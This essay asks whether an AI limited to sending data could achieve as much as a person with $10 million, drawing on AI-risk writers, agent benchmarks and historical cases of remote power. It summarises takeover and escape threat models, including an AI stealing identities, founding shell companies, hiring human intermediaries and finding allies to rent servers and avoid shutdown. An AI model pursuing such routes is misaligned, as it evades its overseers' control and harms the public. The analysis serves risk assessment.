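# Could an AI that can only send data achieve as much as a well-funded person?

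## What does it mean for an AI to be limited to sending data?

An AI model is a program that runs on a server. It can change things outside the server only by sending data to a person or a machine, which then acts. Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2007 about how much this restriction matters. Some think a capable AI with an internet connection could do most of what a rich and capable person can do, because so much of modern life already depends on messages and payments. Others expect such an AI to stay weak however clever it becomes, because it could never meet anyone or lift anything. The answer matters to developers because they decide what their systems may access, from a single chat window to a company's bank account.

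### How a few hundred bytes move half a tonne

When someone orders twenty bags of cement from an online builders' merchant, their browser sends the shop an item number, a quantity, a delivery address and a token that stands for a bank card. This takes up a few hundred bytes, about as much as two or three text messages. The shop's server passes the payment details to a card processor, which asks the buyer's bank for approval. If the bank approves, the shop's software adds a line to a picking list. A warehouse worker reads the line and loads a pallet, and a driver delivers the half tonne of cement the next morning.

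The buyer did hardly any of the work in that chain. The merchant had already hired the staff, bought the lorry and written the software that turns an order into a delivery. The same bytes would produce an error message if sent to a weather station. The amount of data doesn't determine its effect either, since the bank's approval needs only one bit, while a terabyte of video on a disk that nobody opens moves nothing.

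The effect of a message depends much more on what the recipient is ready to do, and for whom, than on the message's size. For example, a merchant taking a card payment does not care whether the buyer is human, but the bank checked somebody's identity before it issued the card.

### Who has argued about it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this question in 2007 in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. He challenged readers to explain why an AI without a robot body could do nothing interesting over the internet, when soft-bodied humans had come to dominate animals with teeth and claws. Yudkowsky answered the objection that an AI would have no money by pointing out that early humans had none either. They invented it, and it works because people keep believing in it. He also remarked that bees will not sell honey for a bank transfer. By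 the same reasoning, money helps an AI only among people who will accept it.

Two essays from 2022 made the case in more detail. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than humans could still overpower humanity if enough of them ran at once and cooperated. He compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet, attacking civilisation using only the internet. The blogger José Luis Ricón, in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, set aside the assumptions sceptics find most far-fetched, such as advanced nanotechnology and superhuman persuasion, and still found plenty of danger in speed, memory and planning. Ricón added that the AI needs a society that rents out computing to near-anonymous customers and conducts much of its personal life through screens, a condition that fits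 the cement order well. A data centre running a very capable AI in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee took the sceptical side in 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. Lee argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Lee's example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible but could not build one in a garage. Building it took a government programme with tens of thousands of workers, and President Truman decided how to use it. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares, in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* takes the optimistic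 view of AI's reach, stating that an AI with direct internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer.

Nearly all of this writing is about whether AI could defeat humanity as a whole. That is much harder than matching one rich person, so arguments that AI couldn't do it often don't show that AI would achieve less than a rich person. For example, an AI that can only send data might be unable to build an atomic bomb, but a private citizen with a few million dollars couldn't have built one either.

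### The data-only AI and its channels

A data-only AI has no body or robot of its own and affects the world only by sending data. By-products such as heat from its server do not count as effects. An AI built into its own robot is not data-only, but one that steers somebody else's drone over a network is, because the drone moves only while its control system accepts the AI's commands.

How much a data-only AI can do depends heavily on its channel, the route its output takes to reach people or machines. Channels range from one that carries only yes/no answers to full internet access with a funded bank account. Four cases cover most of this range.

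| Channel | What the AI can send | What must happen before anything physical follows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one overseer | Anything from a yes or no to a long text, for one responsible person | The overseer acts on the answer |
| Conversation with the public | Text or speech to many users | At least one user acts on it |
| Internet access | Web requests and messages to strangers, including attempts at hacking | A stranger helps without pay, or a machine accepts the command |
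| Internet access with money and accounts | The same, plus payments, orders and job offers | A seller or worker takes the money and delivers |

Developers commonly restrict where an AI can send data by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can reach. The strictest version adds an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from any outside network, so the AI can send data only to the people in the room.

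These cases overlap, since any user in a public conversation can place an order on the AI's behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It site, stress that an AI able to talk to users is not really trapped. They point to the users who demanded GPT-4o's return after OpenAI switched it off, although the model had not tried to recruit them. How quickly an AI's influence falls as its channel narrows is unsettled.

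Ricón's Nintil essay distinguishes oracles, which answer a question and then do nothing more, from agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal and adjust to the results. Ordering cement once doesn't require an agent, but building a house by mail order does, because deliveries get lost and builders call with questions. Ricón considers oracles the lesser problem but expects that people could turn them into agents fairly easily.

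### The human yardstick

In this report, a "well-funded person" is one capable adult with about $10 million who is free to travel and meet people. That is enough money to employ 25 people for four years at $100,000 each per year, but not to build a chip factory, which costs billions. A "remote person" is the same adult with the same money who can act only through a computer and a phone.

People who debate the power of data-only AI tend to slide between three claims:

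- The AI can achieve as much as the remote person.
- The AI can achieve as much as the well-funded person.
- The AI can achieve more than either of them.

If an AI is as good as a capable adult at everything people do with a keyboard or a phone, and has the same money to spend, it almost follows that it could achieve as much as a person working remotely. It could send exactly the same messages as that person. Recipients who see only the messages would react in the same way, and the same physical events would follow. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post builds this level of skill into its definition by assuming an AI that "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". Given that assumption, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether actual systems meet it.

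The word "nearly" allows for cases in which the recipient also considers who sent the message. A bank may ask for a passport, and a friend of twenty years might lend money because of the friendship. A person working remotely from a desk still has these assets, which the AI never had.

To conclude that the AI could achieve as much as a well-funded person, we must also assume that physical presence adds little that money and messages cannot buy. This assumption is about humans, so it could be tested without any AI by comparing people who work remotely with people who turn up. In its favour, a remote millionaire can hire a manager to inspect the site and shake hands. The manager is an intermediary, a person or firm that carries out physical acts for someone who only sends messages or money. But intermediaries cost money and take time, and some cheat or reveal secrets. Lee, in Understanding AI,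 argues that face-to-face conversation persuades better than calls or emails, and that an AI with serious plans would need co-conspirators who keep a secret for months or years. This argument is strong for secret projects but much weaker for a legal business whose staff only want their wages.

The AI can exceed both people only if its advantages apply to whatever is holding projects up. An AI that writes the cement order in one second instead of one minute still gets its cement the next morning. But if the obstacle is reading ten thousand planning documents, the gain could be enormous. Knowing that an AI has human-level skill doesn't tell us which kind of obstacle is more common.

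### What the AI lacks and what it gains

An AI's most concrete handicap is its lack of a legal identity, which ordinarily prevents it from opening a bank account or signing a lease in its own name. In Ricón's Nintil essay, the AI gets around this by stealing someone's personal details, founding a company through an online service with light identity checks, and hiring an assistant who represents the company in person but never meets the "founder". The plan may be workable, but it depends on a real person's identity at the start and a real person's presence from then on.

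An AI starts with no family, old colleagues or school friends to trust it, though it might build a reputation over time, as an anonymous online seller does. It also has no body, so it cannot check for itself whether a delivery of cement has arrived and must rely on a photograph or somebody's word.

The AI also runs on servers that belong to others, who can switch them off. No human employee faces anything quite like that. Karnofsky concedes in Cold Takes that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but expects them to find human allies who would rent servers for them. Ricón is more hopeful about containment, arguing that a very large model runs well only in large data centres, which a handful of fairly secure companies control. Lee adds that the data centres and the networks around them need many people to keep them running.

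The AI does have the advantage of speed. Ricón imagines a system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person. Current products are more modest, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 runs 2.5 times faster for customers who pay twice the price.

An AI can also run as many copies at once, each a separate running instance of the same model. Karnofsky estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Ricón objected that this estimate leaves out memory, and calculated that the machines that trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, could hold only about 90 copies of it at a time. Ricón allowed that better engineering might raise that number a hundredfold, which would still be far below Karnofsky's figure.

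The last gain is breadth of knowledge. Ricón gives the example of an AI that gets into a department store's records and immediately recognises a customer as someone in the nuclear chain of command, whose name an ordinary hacker would not recognise.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The argument that such an AI would equal a remote person assumes that it has human-level skill at remote work. Current agents have that skill for some tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (September 2026) showed the model filling in online forms, hunting for an apartment and handling an appointment at a motor-vehicle office. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review based on early access, reported that the model could hand out work to other agents and check the results for under $6 an hour. The review is enthusiastic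 and mostly about AI engineering.

Tests on paid work are less encouraging. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best score in July 2026 was 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the index came out less than a year before, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

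The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The verdict was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that a November round included those two newer models, and still no model met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

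Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, ran the trial closest to the question of acting in the world. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of human attention a month. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) recounts that the model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped it when it asked permission to start sending records requests to those governments, because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them too little in return.

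## Does the human defeat of large animals show that a weak body is no obstacle?

Most of the large land animals left on Earth live where people allow them to, although many of them could kill an unarmed person in seconds. Yudkowsky's challenge about AIs without robot bodies, in his essay for MIRI, rests on that fact. He tells it as a fable about "Squishy Things", but the steps of the argument are easy to separate:

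1. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and no metal tools.
2. An observer who judged them by their bodies would have ruled out most of what they later did. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, their bodies could never get hot enough to melt metal, and DNA was far too small for them to handle.
3. Humans did all of these things anyway, because of their intelligence.
4. So the body of an intelligent creature is a poor guide to what it will eventually achieve.
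5. So an AI's lack of a body doesn't show that it can do nothing interesting over the internet.

The conclusion removes one reason for dismissing a data-only AI, but it gives no estimate of what such an AI could do. Yudkowsky's observer also misjudges how quickly humans will progress. Because the observer has only ever seen change happen through evolution, it predicts that humans will need at least ten million years to start flying between continents.

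Step 1 slightly understates human physical ability, since people throw better than any other animal and can keep running in heat that stops most mammals. But the weakest steps are step 3, which attributes the defeat of large animals entirely to intelligence, and step 5, which extends the conclusion from a weak body to no body at all.

### How people killed animals many times their size

A lone hunter with a spear had poor odds against a healthy adult mammoth. *Clovis points and foreshafts under braced weapon compression* (Byram, Lightfoot and Sunseri, 2024) collects accounts of how people in historical times killed large animals without relying on guns. Elephant hunters depended on surprise and on getting close enough to stab the animal repeatedly. Boar and bear hunters often worked in groups, with dogs to drive or corner the prey. Many archaeologists think that early hunters also needed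 ground that would trap an animal, such as a bog. A spear-thrower, a hooked stick that acts as an extension of the arm, let them throw light darts from further away.

Byram and colleagues were most interested in the braced spear, or pike. The hunter plants the butt of the shaft in the ground, points the tip at the animal and lets it charge. Among the Han people of the Yukon, a hunter would call like a raven to attract a grizzly bear, which came expecting to find a dead moose. When the bear sprang, the hunter put the tip to its throat and jammed the butt into the earth, so that the bear's own weight drove the spear in.

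The benefit comes from kinetic energy, which is half the moving mass times the square of its speed. A human arm can give a spear only a limited amount of energy, whereas a charging animal already has kinetic energy from its own motion.

| What moves | Mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear thrown by hand | 0.8 | 16 | 102 |
| Dart from a spear-thrower | 0.3 | 34 | 173 |
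| Spear thrust with the hunter's weight behind it | 65 | 4.5 | 660 |
| Mammoth or similar animal turning onto a pike | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Boar charging a pike | 120 | 7 | 2,940 |
| Giant short-faced bear charging a pike | 400 | 9 | 16,200 |

These are rough estimates by Byram and colleagues, who counted only part of most animals' mass because the ground carries the rest. Even so, a mammoth turning slowly onto a pike would strike it with about twenty times the energy of a thrown spear.

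The idea that anyone hunted mammoths this way is still only a hypothesis. Byram and colleagues proposed it for the Clovis people, who spread across much of North America about 13,000 years ago and left distinctive grooved stone points. The researchers dropped weights onto replicas of these points. A sharp one went through wet cowhide at 4 to 8 joules. Against an oak plank, which stood in for bone, the lashings gave way at 39 to 62 joules, before the stone would have shattered, so a hunter might have lost the binding and kept the valuable parts. But the experiment had no moving target, and nobody has found a Clovis point still attached to a shaft. The historical accounts of bracing cover bears, boars, lions and jaguars, but include no detailed case of an elephant.

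### Hunters or scavengers?

The most direct evidence of what Clovis people ate comes from an 18-month-old boy who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago. The carbon and nitrogen isotopes in a nursing infant's bones depend on the mother's diet. Chatters, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet*, corrected for the effect of breast milk and compared the result with animals from the region. They estimated that mammoth supplied 35% to 40% of the mother's protein, and small mammals about 4%. Her diet was closest to that of the scimitar-toothed cat, which many researchers think specialised in young mammoths.

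One family's meals can't show how a whole people lived, but in July 2026 Potter, Chatters and others published a broader survey of animal bones from 50 sites between Alaska and South America. They concluded that the largest plant-eaters supplied 83% to 88% of the food, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*. Mammoths and ground sloths dominated the sites even though they were rare in the landscape, while rabbits and mice hardly appeared, though they must have been everywhere.

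People can eat a mammoth without having killed it, though. Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* reports that Metin Eren of Kent State University and four colleagues reviewed the 15 well-documented sites where Clovis points lay with the remains of mammoths or their relatives. They found no reliable way to tell hunting from scavenging. David Meltzer, one of the five, suggested that the Montana mother's nitrogen values might have come from eating maggots. Eren had earlier estimated that a woolly mammoth's skin, fat and fur were seven to twelve inches thick together, and argued in Archaeology that Clovis points were more likely butchers' knives than killing weapons.

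Even Meltzer thinks Clovis people probably hunted some mammoths, and the evidence for hunting is firmer in Europe. *Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* reports that bones at two Belgian caves suggest hunters picked out young mammoths and possibly their mothers. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that people with weak bodies could kill much stronger animals, and the grizzlies that died on braced spears are enough to show that.

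### The extinctions and their time scale

Wiping out mammoths is a much greater feat than killing one. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived the last 50,000 years or so. The review attributes the losses to humans and finds little support for climate as a major cause. Small animals mostly survived, unlike in any other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years. The losses came at widely different times in different regions, and the biggest animals tended to disappear after people arrived or became more numerous.

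DNA from living animals supports the same conclusion. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) reconstructed the past populations of 139 large living species and found declines in 91% of them. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the expansion of humans across the world explains this pattern better than climate does.

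North America is the most disputed case. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) used radiocarbon dates to estimate human and large-animal populations over time, and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) applied a different statistical method to the same data and found that animal numbers followed the climate and bore no relation to human numbers. Eren sees no definitive evidence that people contributed to the loss of North America's mammoths and their relatives. But Potter's team found that extinction followed human arrival southwards, from about 13,300 years ago in Alaska to about 11,600 years ago in South America, with climate change as an added pressure.

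The worldwide pattern makes humans the likelier main cause, even if some American species would have died out anyway. But if people caused all the extinctions, it took them about 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations. Even the American wave lasted some 1,700 years. Nobody planned the extinctions, and few of the hunters could have known about them. They were the combined effect of many people hunting for food, so they are a poor precedent for what one mind could do on purpose.

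### Humans had hands

Yudkowsky's Squishy Things had weak fingers, but everything they later built started with those fingers. In the Yukon bear hunt, a raven call, which is purely a signal, brought a grizzly to the place the hunter had chosen. A data-only AI with a loudspeaker could also lure the bear, but it would lack the pole needed to kill it and the two hands needed to hold the pole.

A defender of the analogy can reply that a data-only AI, despite having no hands, could order materials from a builders' merchant, while the first hunters had no factories to supply them. But the AI would still have to pay or persuade people to do physical work that the hunters could do themselves.

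### One clever person achieves very little alone

In Understanding AI, Lee disputes step 3 by imagining a modern man sent back 100,000 years. He asks whether the man could use his superior intelligence to dominate a nearby tribe of Neanderthals. Lee thinks he could not, because even an expert on modern weapons would starve or be killed by the Neanderthals long before he could make a gun. Lee thinks intelligence gave humans power mainly by letting them form larger societies, in which some people could spend their lives on mining or metalwork.

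*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a similar point with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average person in present-day America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because other people worked things out, shared them and saved them up, and because banks and the internet help strangers cooperate. Grace writes that a human-level mind without any of this gets "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

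The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this idea in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is Burke and Wills, explorers who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a local plant, without the careful preparation that Aboriginal people used to make it safe. The explorers were not stupid, but nobody had taught them how to prepare it. Potter's team uses the same idea to explain how people spread so fast through the Americas. Hunter-gatherers who enter new country typically need generations to learn its plants and smaller game, but mammoth hunters could take most of what they knew with them.

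These points are persuasive about humans, but they weaken the case for AI less than they seem to. Like Bob, a data-only AI has a modern economy around it and can draw on much of humanity's written knowledge. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating. Many copies of one model might also take the place of the group. The AI will lack some knowledge, because people also learn by copying each other, and a factory contains know-how that its builders never wrote down.

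Grace's argument is more of a problem for stories about an AI conquering the world than for the claim that it could match a well-funded person. Someone twice as clever as everybody else can get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but not technology that is twice as good. Even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, the atomic bomb project took years of work. But a person with $10 million has the same limitation, so it would not put an AI that could buy the same things on the same terms at a disadvantage.

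However, Grace points out that a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and people may choose not to treat an AI that way.

### Unwilling cats and surviving emus

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, doubted that intelligence gives much control over anyone who doesn't want to cooperate. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, he imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. He argued that Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could have studied cat psychology for his whole career and still failed to move the cat. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking. He then replaced Hawking with Albert Einstein, who was burly, and thought the cat still had a decent chance of staying out of the carrier.

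Hawking would presumably have asked an assistant to put the cat in its carrier. A cat is a bad stand-in for the people an AI would deal with, because it can't read an offer or spend a wage. People can be hired to do physical work without being outwitted. Cegłowski also suspected that a vastly superior mind might be unable to think like a human, just as people can't think like cats. That may be true of some future system, but an AI that has learned from human writing and works at roughly human level doesn't have this problem. The cat is still a fair model for people who are set on refusing, such as a guard who has decided not to open a door.

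Cegłowski uses emus to argue that even organised groups with weapons can lose to less intelligent animals. In his version, Australian troops with machine guns on trucks fought the birds in the 1930s, and the emus scattered and won. He told the story as a joke, and the real campaign was tiny. In late 1932 an artillery major took two soldiers and two machine guns to the wheat country of Western Australia, where some 20,000 emus were eating the crops. They killed perhaps a thousand. In 1934 a bounty scheme led to more than 57,000 claims in six months. Offering money to scattered people who knew the area worked far better than sending soldiers, and a data-only AI with funds could make a similar offer.

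Grace's version of the worry is that intelligence often doesn't turn into power at all. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Among people, someone with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Someone who saved all of the extra $18,500 each year would take about 540 years to reach a well-funded person's $10 million.

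Grace argues that human ability varies widely, at least in some fields, in response to a defender who might say that all humans are too alike for these comparisons to tell us much. The gap between the best and worst chess players is about 2,000 rating points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. The earnings figures seem to me the best evidence against step 3, because they suggest that money, allies and reputation account for much of what Yudkowsky credits to intelligence.

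### The mammoths did not own the hunters' food

Mammoths could trample hunters but could not deliberately cut off their food, whereas people can shut down an AI's servers because they own and maintain them. Grace adds that payment for an AI's work would normally go to its owner, so even a very productive AI might build up nothing of its own. Potter also notes that American mammoths had not learned to be wary of human hunters, while people have been publishing warnings about AI for decades.

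People can influence those they depend on. Few millionaires grow their own food. They rely on shops that profit from serving them, and an AI that earns money for its owner would keep its servers for much the same reason. But this applies only to projects that the owner approves of or doesn't notice. The hunting record isn't evidence about what happens when the owner objects, because an owner can turn the AI off and mammoths had no such power over the hunters.

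### A few hundred Spaniards

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed a closer precedent in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Their opponents were equally intelligent, far more numerous and fighting on home ground. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally overcome a huge society within a few years, even if it knows little about that society at the start.

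Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs did most of the fighting for Cortés, and smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1520. Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a civil war. When readers pressed him about disease, Kokotajlo added that the lesson may hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about AI because Cortés won largely by using interpreters to persuade allies to fight. The smallpox epidemic makes it less useful, because the Spaniards neither planned nor understood it. Cortés and Pizarro also took emperors hostage in person, with armed men at their side, which they could hardly have done by sending messages.

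Kokotajlo's examples are also all expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and much the same advantages, but only four of them are known to have survived.

The hunters and the conquistadors took anywhere from two to 50,000 years to prevail, a range far too wide to predict how fast an AI would gain power. The analogy supports Yudkowsky's modest conclusion that a creature can look physically helpless and still gain enormous power over the physical world. It can't show whether an AI that can only send data would match a particular rich person, because that person has also inherited everything humans have learned since they hunted mammoths.

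## How much have people achieved through messages and money alone?

Many people have had to get things done in places they couldn't go, and what they achieved is a better guide to what a data-only AI could do than the history of mammoth hunting. The If Anyone Builds It supplement compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss whom the bosses relied on outside or what eventually happened to the bosses.

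### How much ordinary work needs no presence

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs account for 46% of wages, so on average they pay about 45% more than other jobs. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves and ruled out any that clearly required workers to be there in person, such as those whose workers spend every day outdoors or drive a vehicle.

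Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of American jobs can be done from home. They regard this as an upper limit because they ignored features that make working from home awkward but not impossible. The figure includes nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers, and would fall by about five percentage points without them. Just over 5% of Americans actually worked from home before the pandemic, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs that can be done from home.

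The estimate covers jobs one at a time, so it can't show how much of the economy could run from people's homes. An architect's drawings, for example, are worth little without builders. The estimate also leaves out what a remote person could achieve by hiring those builders. And it assumes that workers have a home address where an employer can send a laptop, and a face to show at an interview, both of which North Korea has gone to great trouble to supply for its remote workers.

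### Bitcoin's absent founder

On 31 October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a cryptography mailing list a link to a nine-page paper describing Bitcoin, a currency without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record of payments, and people who help maintain the record earn new coins. Satoshi released the software in January 2009. Satoshi dealt with everyone through emails and forum posts, and nobody has established who Satoshi was, or whether Satoshi was one person.

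Satoshi put a lot of work into the project but almost no money. Satoshi didn't order any of the machines that maintain the network or meet the people who bought them. Those people ran the machines because they earned new coins for it. In May 2010 a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. By 2021 all the bitcoins in existence were worth more than $1 trillion, and in 2025 researchers at Cambridge estimated that the network's machines used about 0.5% of the world's electricity.

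Satoshi could do this anonymously because anyone could read the code and check that it worked, without having to trust the person who wrote it. But Satoshi soon had little say over what people did with it. In December 2010 Satoshi publicly asked WikiLeaks not to take donations in bitcoin, fearing that the attention would destroy a young project. WikiLeaks started taking them six months later, by which time Satoshi had stopped writing to the other developers. Researchers attribute about a million early coins to Satoshi, who seems never to have spent them, so the case doesn't show how an anonymous person would turn that fortune into buildings or staff.

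### A week of violence ordered from prison

The First Capital Command (PCC), a Brazilian gang, began at a football match in a São Paulo prison in 1993. By 2001 it could start revolts in 29 prisons at once, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Brazil's Powerful Prison Gang*. In May 2006 the state decided to move 765 of the gang's members, including its leaders, to a more secure prison. The leaders used smuggled mobile phones to order an uprising. Inmates rioted in more than 70 prisons, and gang members outside attacked police stations and patrol cars.

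The orders took only some phone calls, and their effect was enormous. PBS's *Brazil* (2008) reports that 82 buses were burned and 17 banks vandalised in a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Inmates Unleash a Torrent of Violence on Brazilian City* reported at the time that some 3 million commuters were stranded or delayed and that many schools and shops closed. An early official count gave 170 deaths, 41 of them police and prison officers.

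The phones were useful only because the PCC already had people who would obey. *Organized criminality in prisons and the attacks of the PCC* describes a disciplined hierarchy whose members carried out orders without question. According to PBS, the gang also relied on lawyers, corrupt officials, and inmates' wives and fiancées. Many of these ties came from marriage or years of sharing cells.

The leaders had much less control over what happened next. A report by Harvard Law School researchers and a Brazilian human rights group found evidence that police executed 51 people in alleged shootouts and killed another 71 as death squads. The gang's attacks stopped after about a week, amid reports of a deal that the state government long denied. Inter Press Service noted that the gang had wanted to protest against the transfers rather than free anyone. Its leaders remained in prison.

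Police also listened in on the gang's calls, according to the European Consortium for Political Research. A month after the uprising, the leaders apparently ordered their street units to kill between five and fifteen prison employees. Police raided the units first and killed 13 suspected attackers, according to a US diplomatic message in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

### Twenty minutes to steal $6 billion

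North Korea's government hackers have stolen more than almost any private person could spend. They took at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments. The US State Department later put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

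In late October 2026 the hackers took far more, about $6.36 billion, from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and moved most of it in about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). That is more than 600 times the fortune of the well-funded person. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts it at 22% of North Korea's economic output in 2025. TRM Labs, a private firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that the country stole $7.4 billion in 2026 alone.

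Some of the thefts depend on fooling people. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing $400 million over 18 months by hijacking messaging apps and recording fake videos, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026).

The thieves have found it harder to keep the money. US investigators froze some of the Binance funds within minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that by 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion. To spend the rest, North Korea usually needs human help. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a nine-step process in which hackers exchange the coins repeatedly to hide where they came from, then pass them to private brokers, mostly in China, who pay out ordinary money. Officials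 have sometimes skipped the brokers and used stablecoins, digital coins whose value follows the dollar, in deals for copper and military equipment.

A lone criminal with the same technical skill would be worse off in two ways. North Korea picks out children who are good at mathematics and gives them three to five years of special training, according to Lee. It also shelters them from foreign police.

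### How to hold an American job from China

The same government also raises money more slowly, through wages. Its IT workers, most of whom live in China, take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. These schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. The regime reportedly takes most of what the workers earn.

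The work is easy to send as data, but an American employer usually mails a new hire a laptop. Somebody in the United States has to receive it, plug it in and attach a device that lets the real worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes an operation that placed workers at more than 100 US companies between 2021 and 2024, using the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, and earned more than $5 million. Six helpers in the United States hosted computers and set up shell companies to receive the pay. Together they received nearly $700,000, about 14% of the proceeds.

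Kejia Wang, who managed the American side of the scheme, travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet his partners. One was a former classmate whom he knew to be North Korean. So the scheme depended on an old acquaintance and travel, even though it sold only remote work. A judge sentenced Wang to nine years in prison and another helper to almost eight. Eight other defendants were still at large in April 2026.

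Arrests of this kind have hurt the helpers more than the business. By the second half of 2024, the workers had moved their operations mainly to Europe, where oversight was looser, according to Kim and Kim's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that US officers raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Researchers expected even that disruption to be brief, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

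The North Koreans now pay people to do surprisingly small tasks in person. The FBI warning that Greig quotes describes Americans who take money to appear on camera, give urine samples or have their fingerprints taken. Some of the North Koreans get a job and then pay a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. Others have hired people to go to a company or a laptop farm and make threats. This is strong evidence that someone working remotely can hire people for specific physical tasks, including unpleasant ones.

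But North Korea, which has spent years earning money through remote work, still puts a supervisor near its workers rather than trusting messages to keep them in line. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes a delegation of IT workers in Russia whose leader had to watch them and make sure they met their earnings targets.

### Rallies organised from St Petersburg

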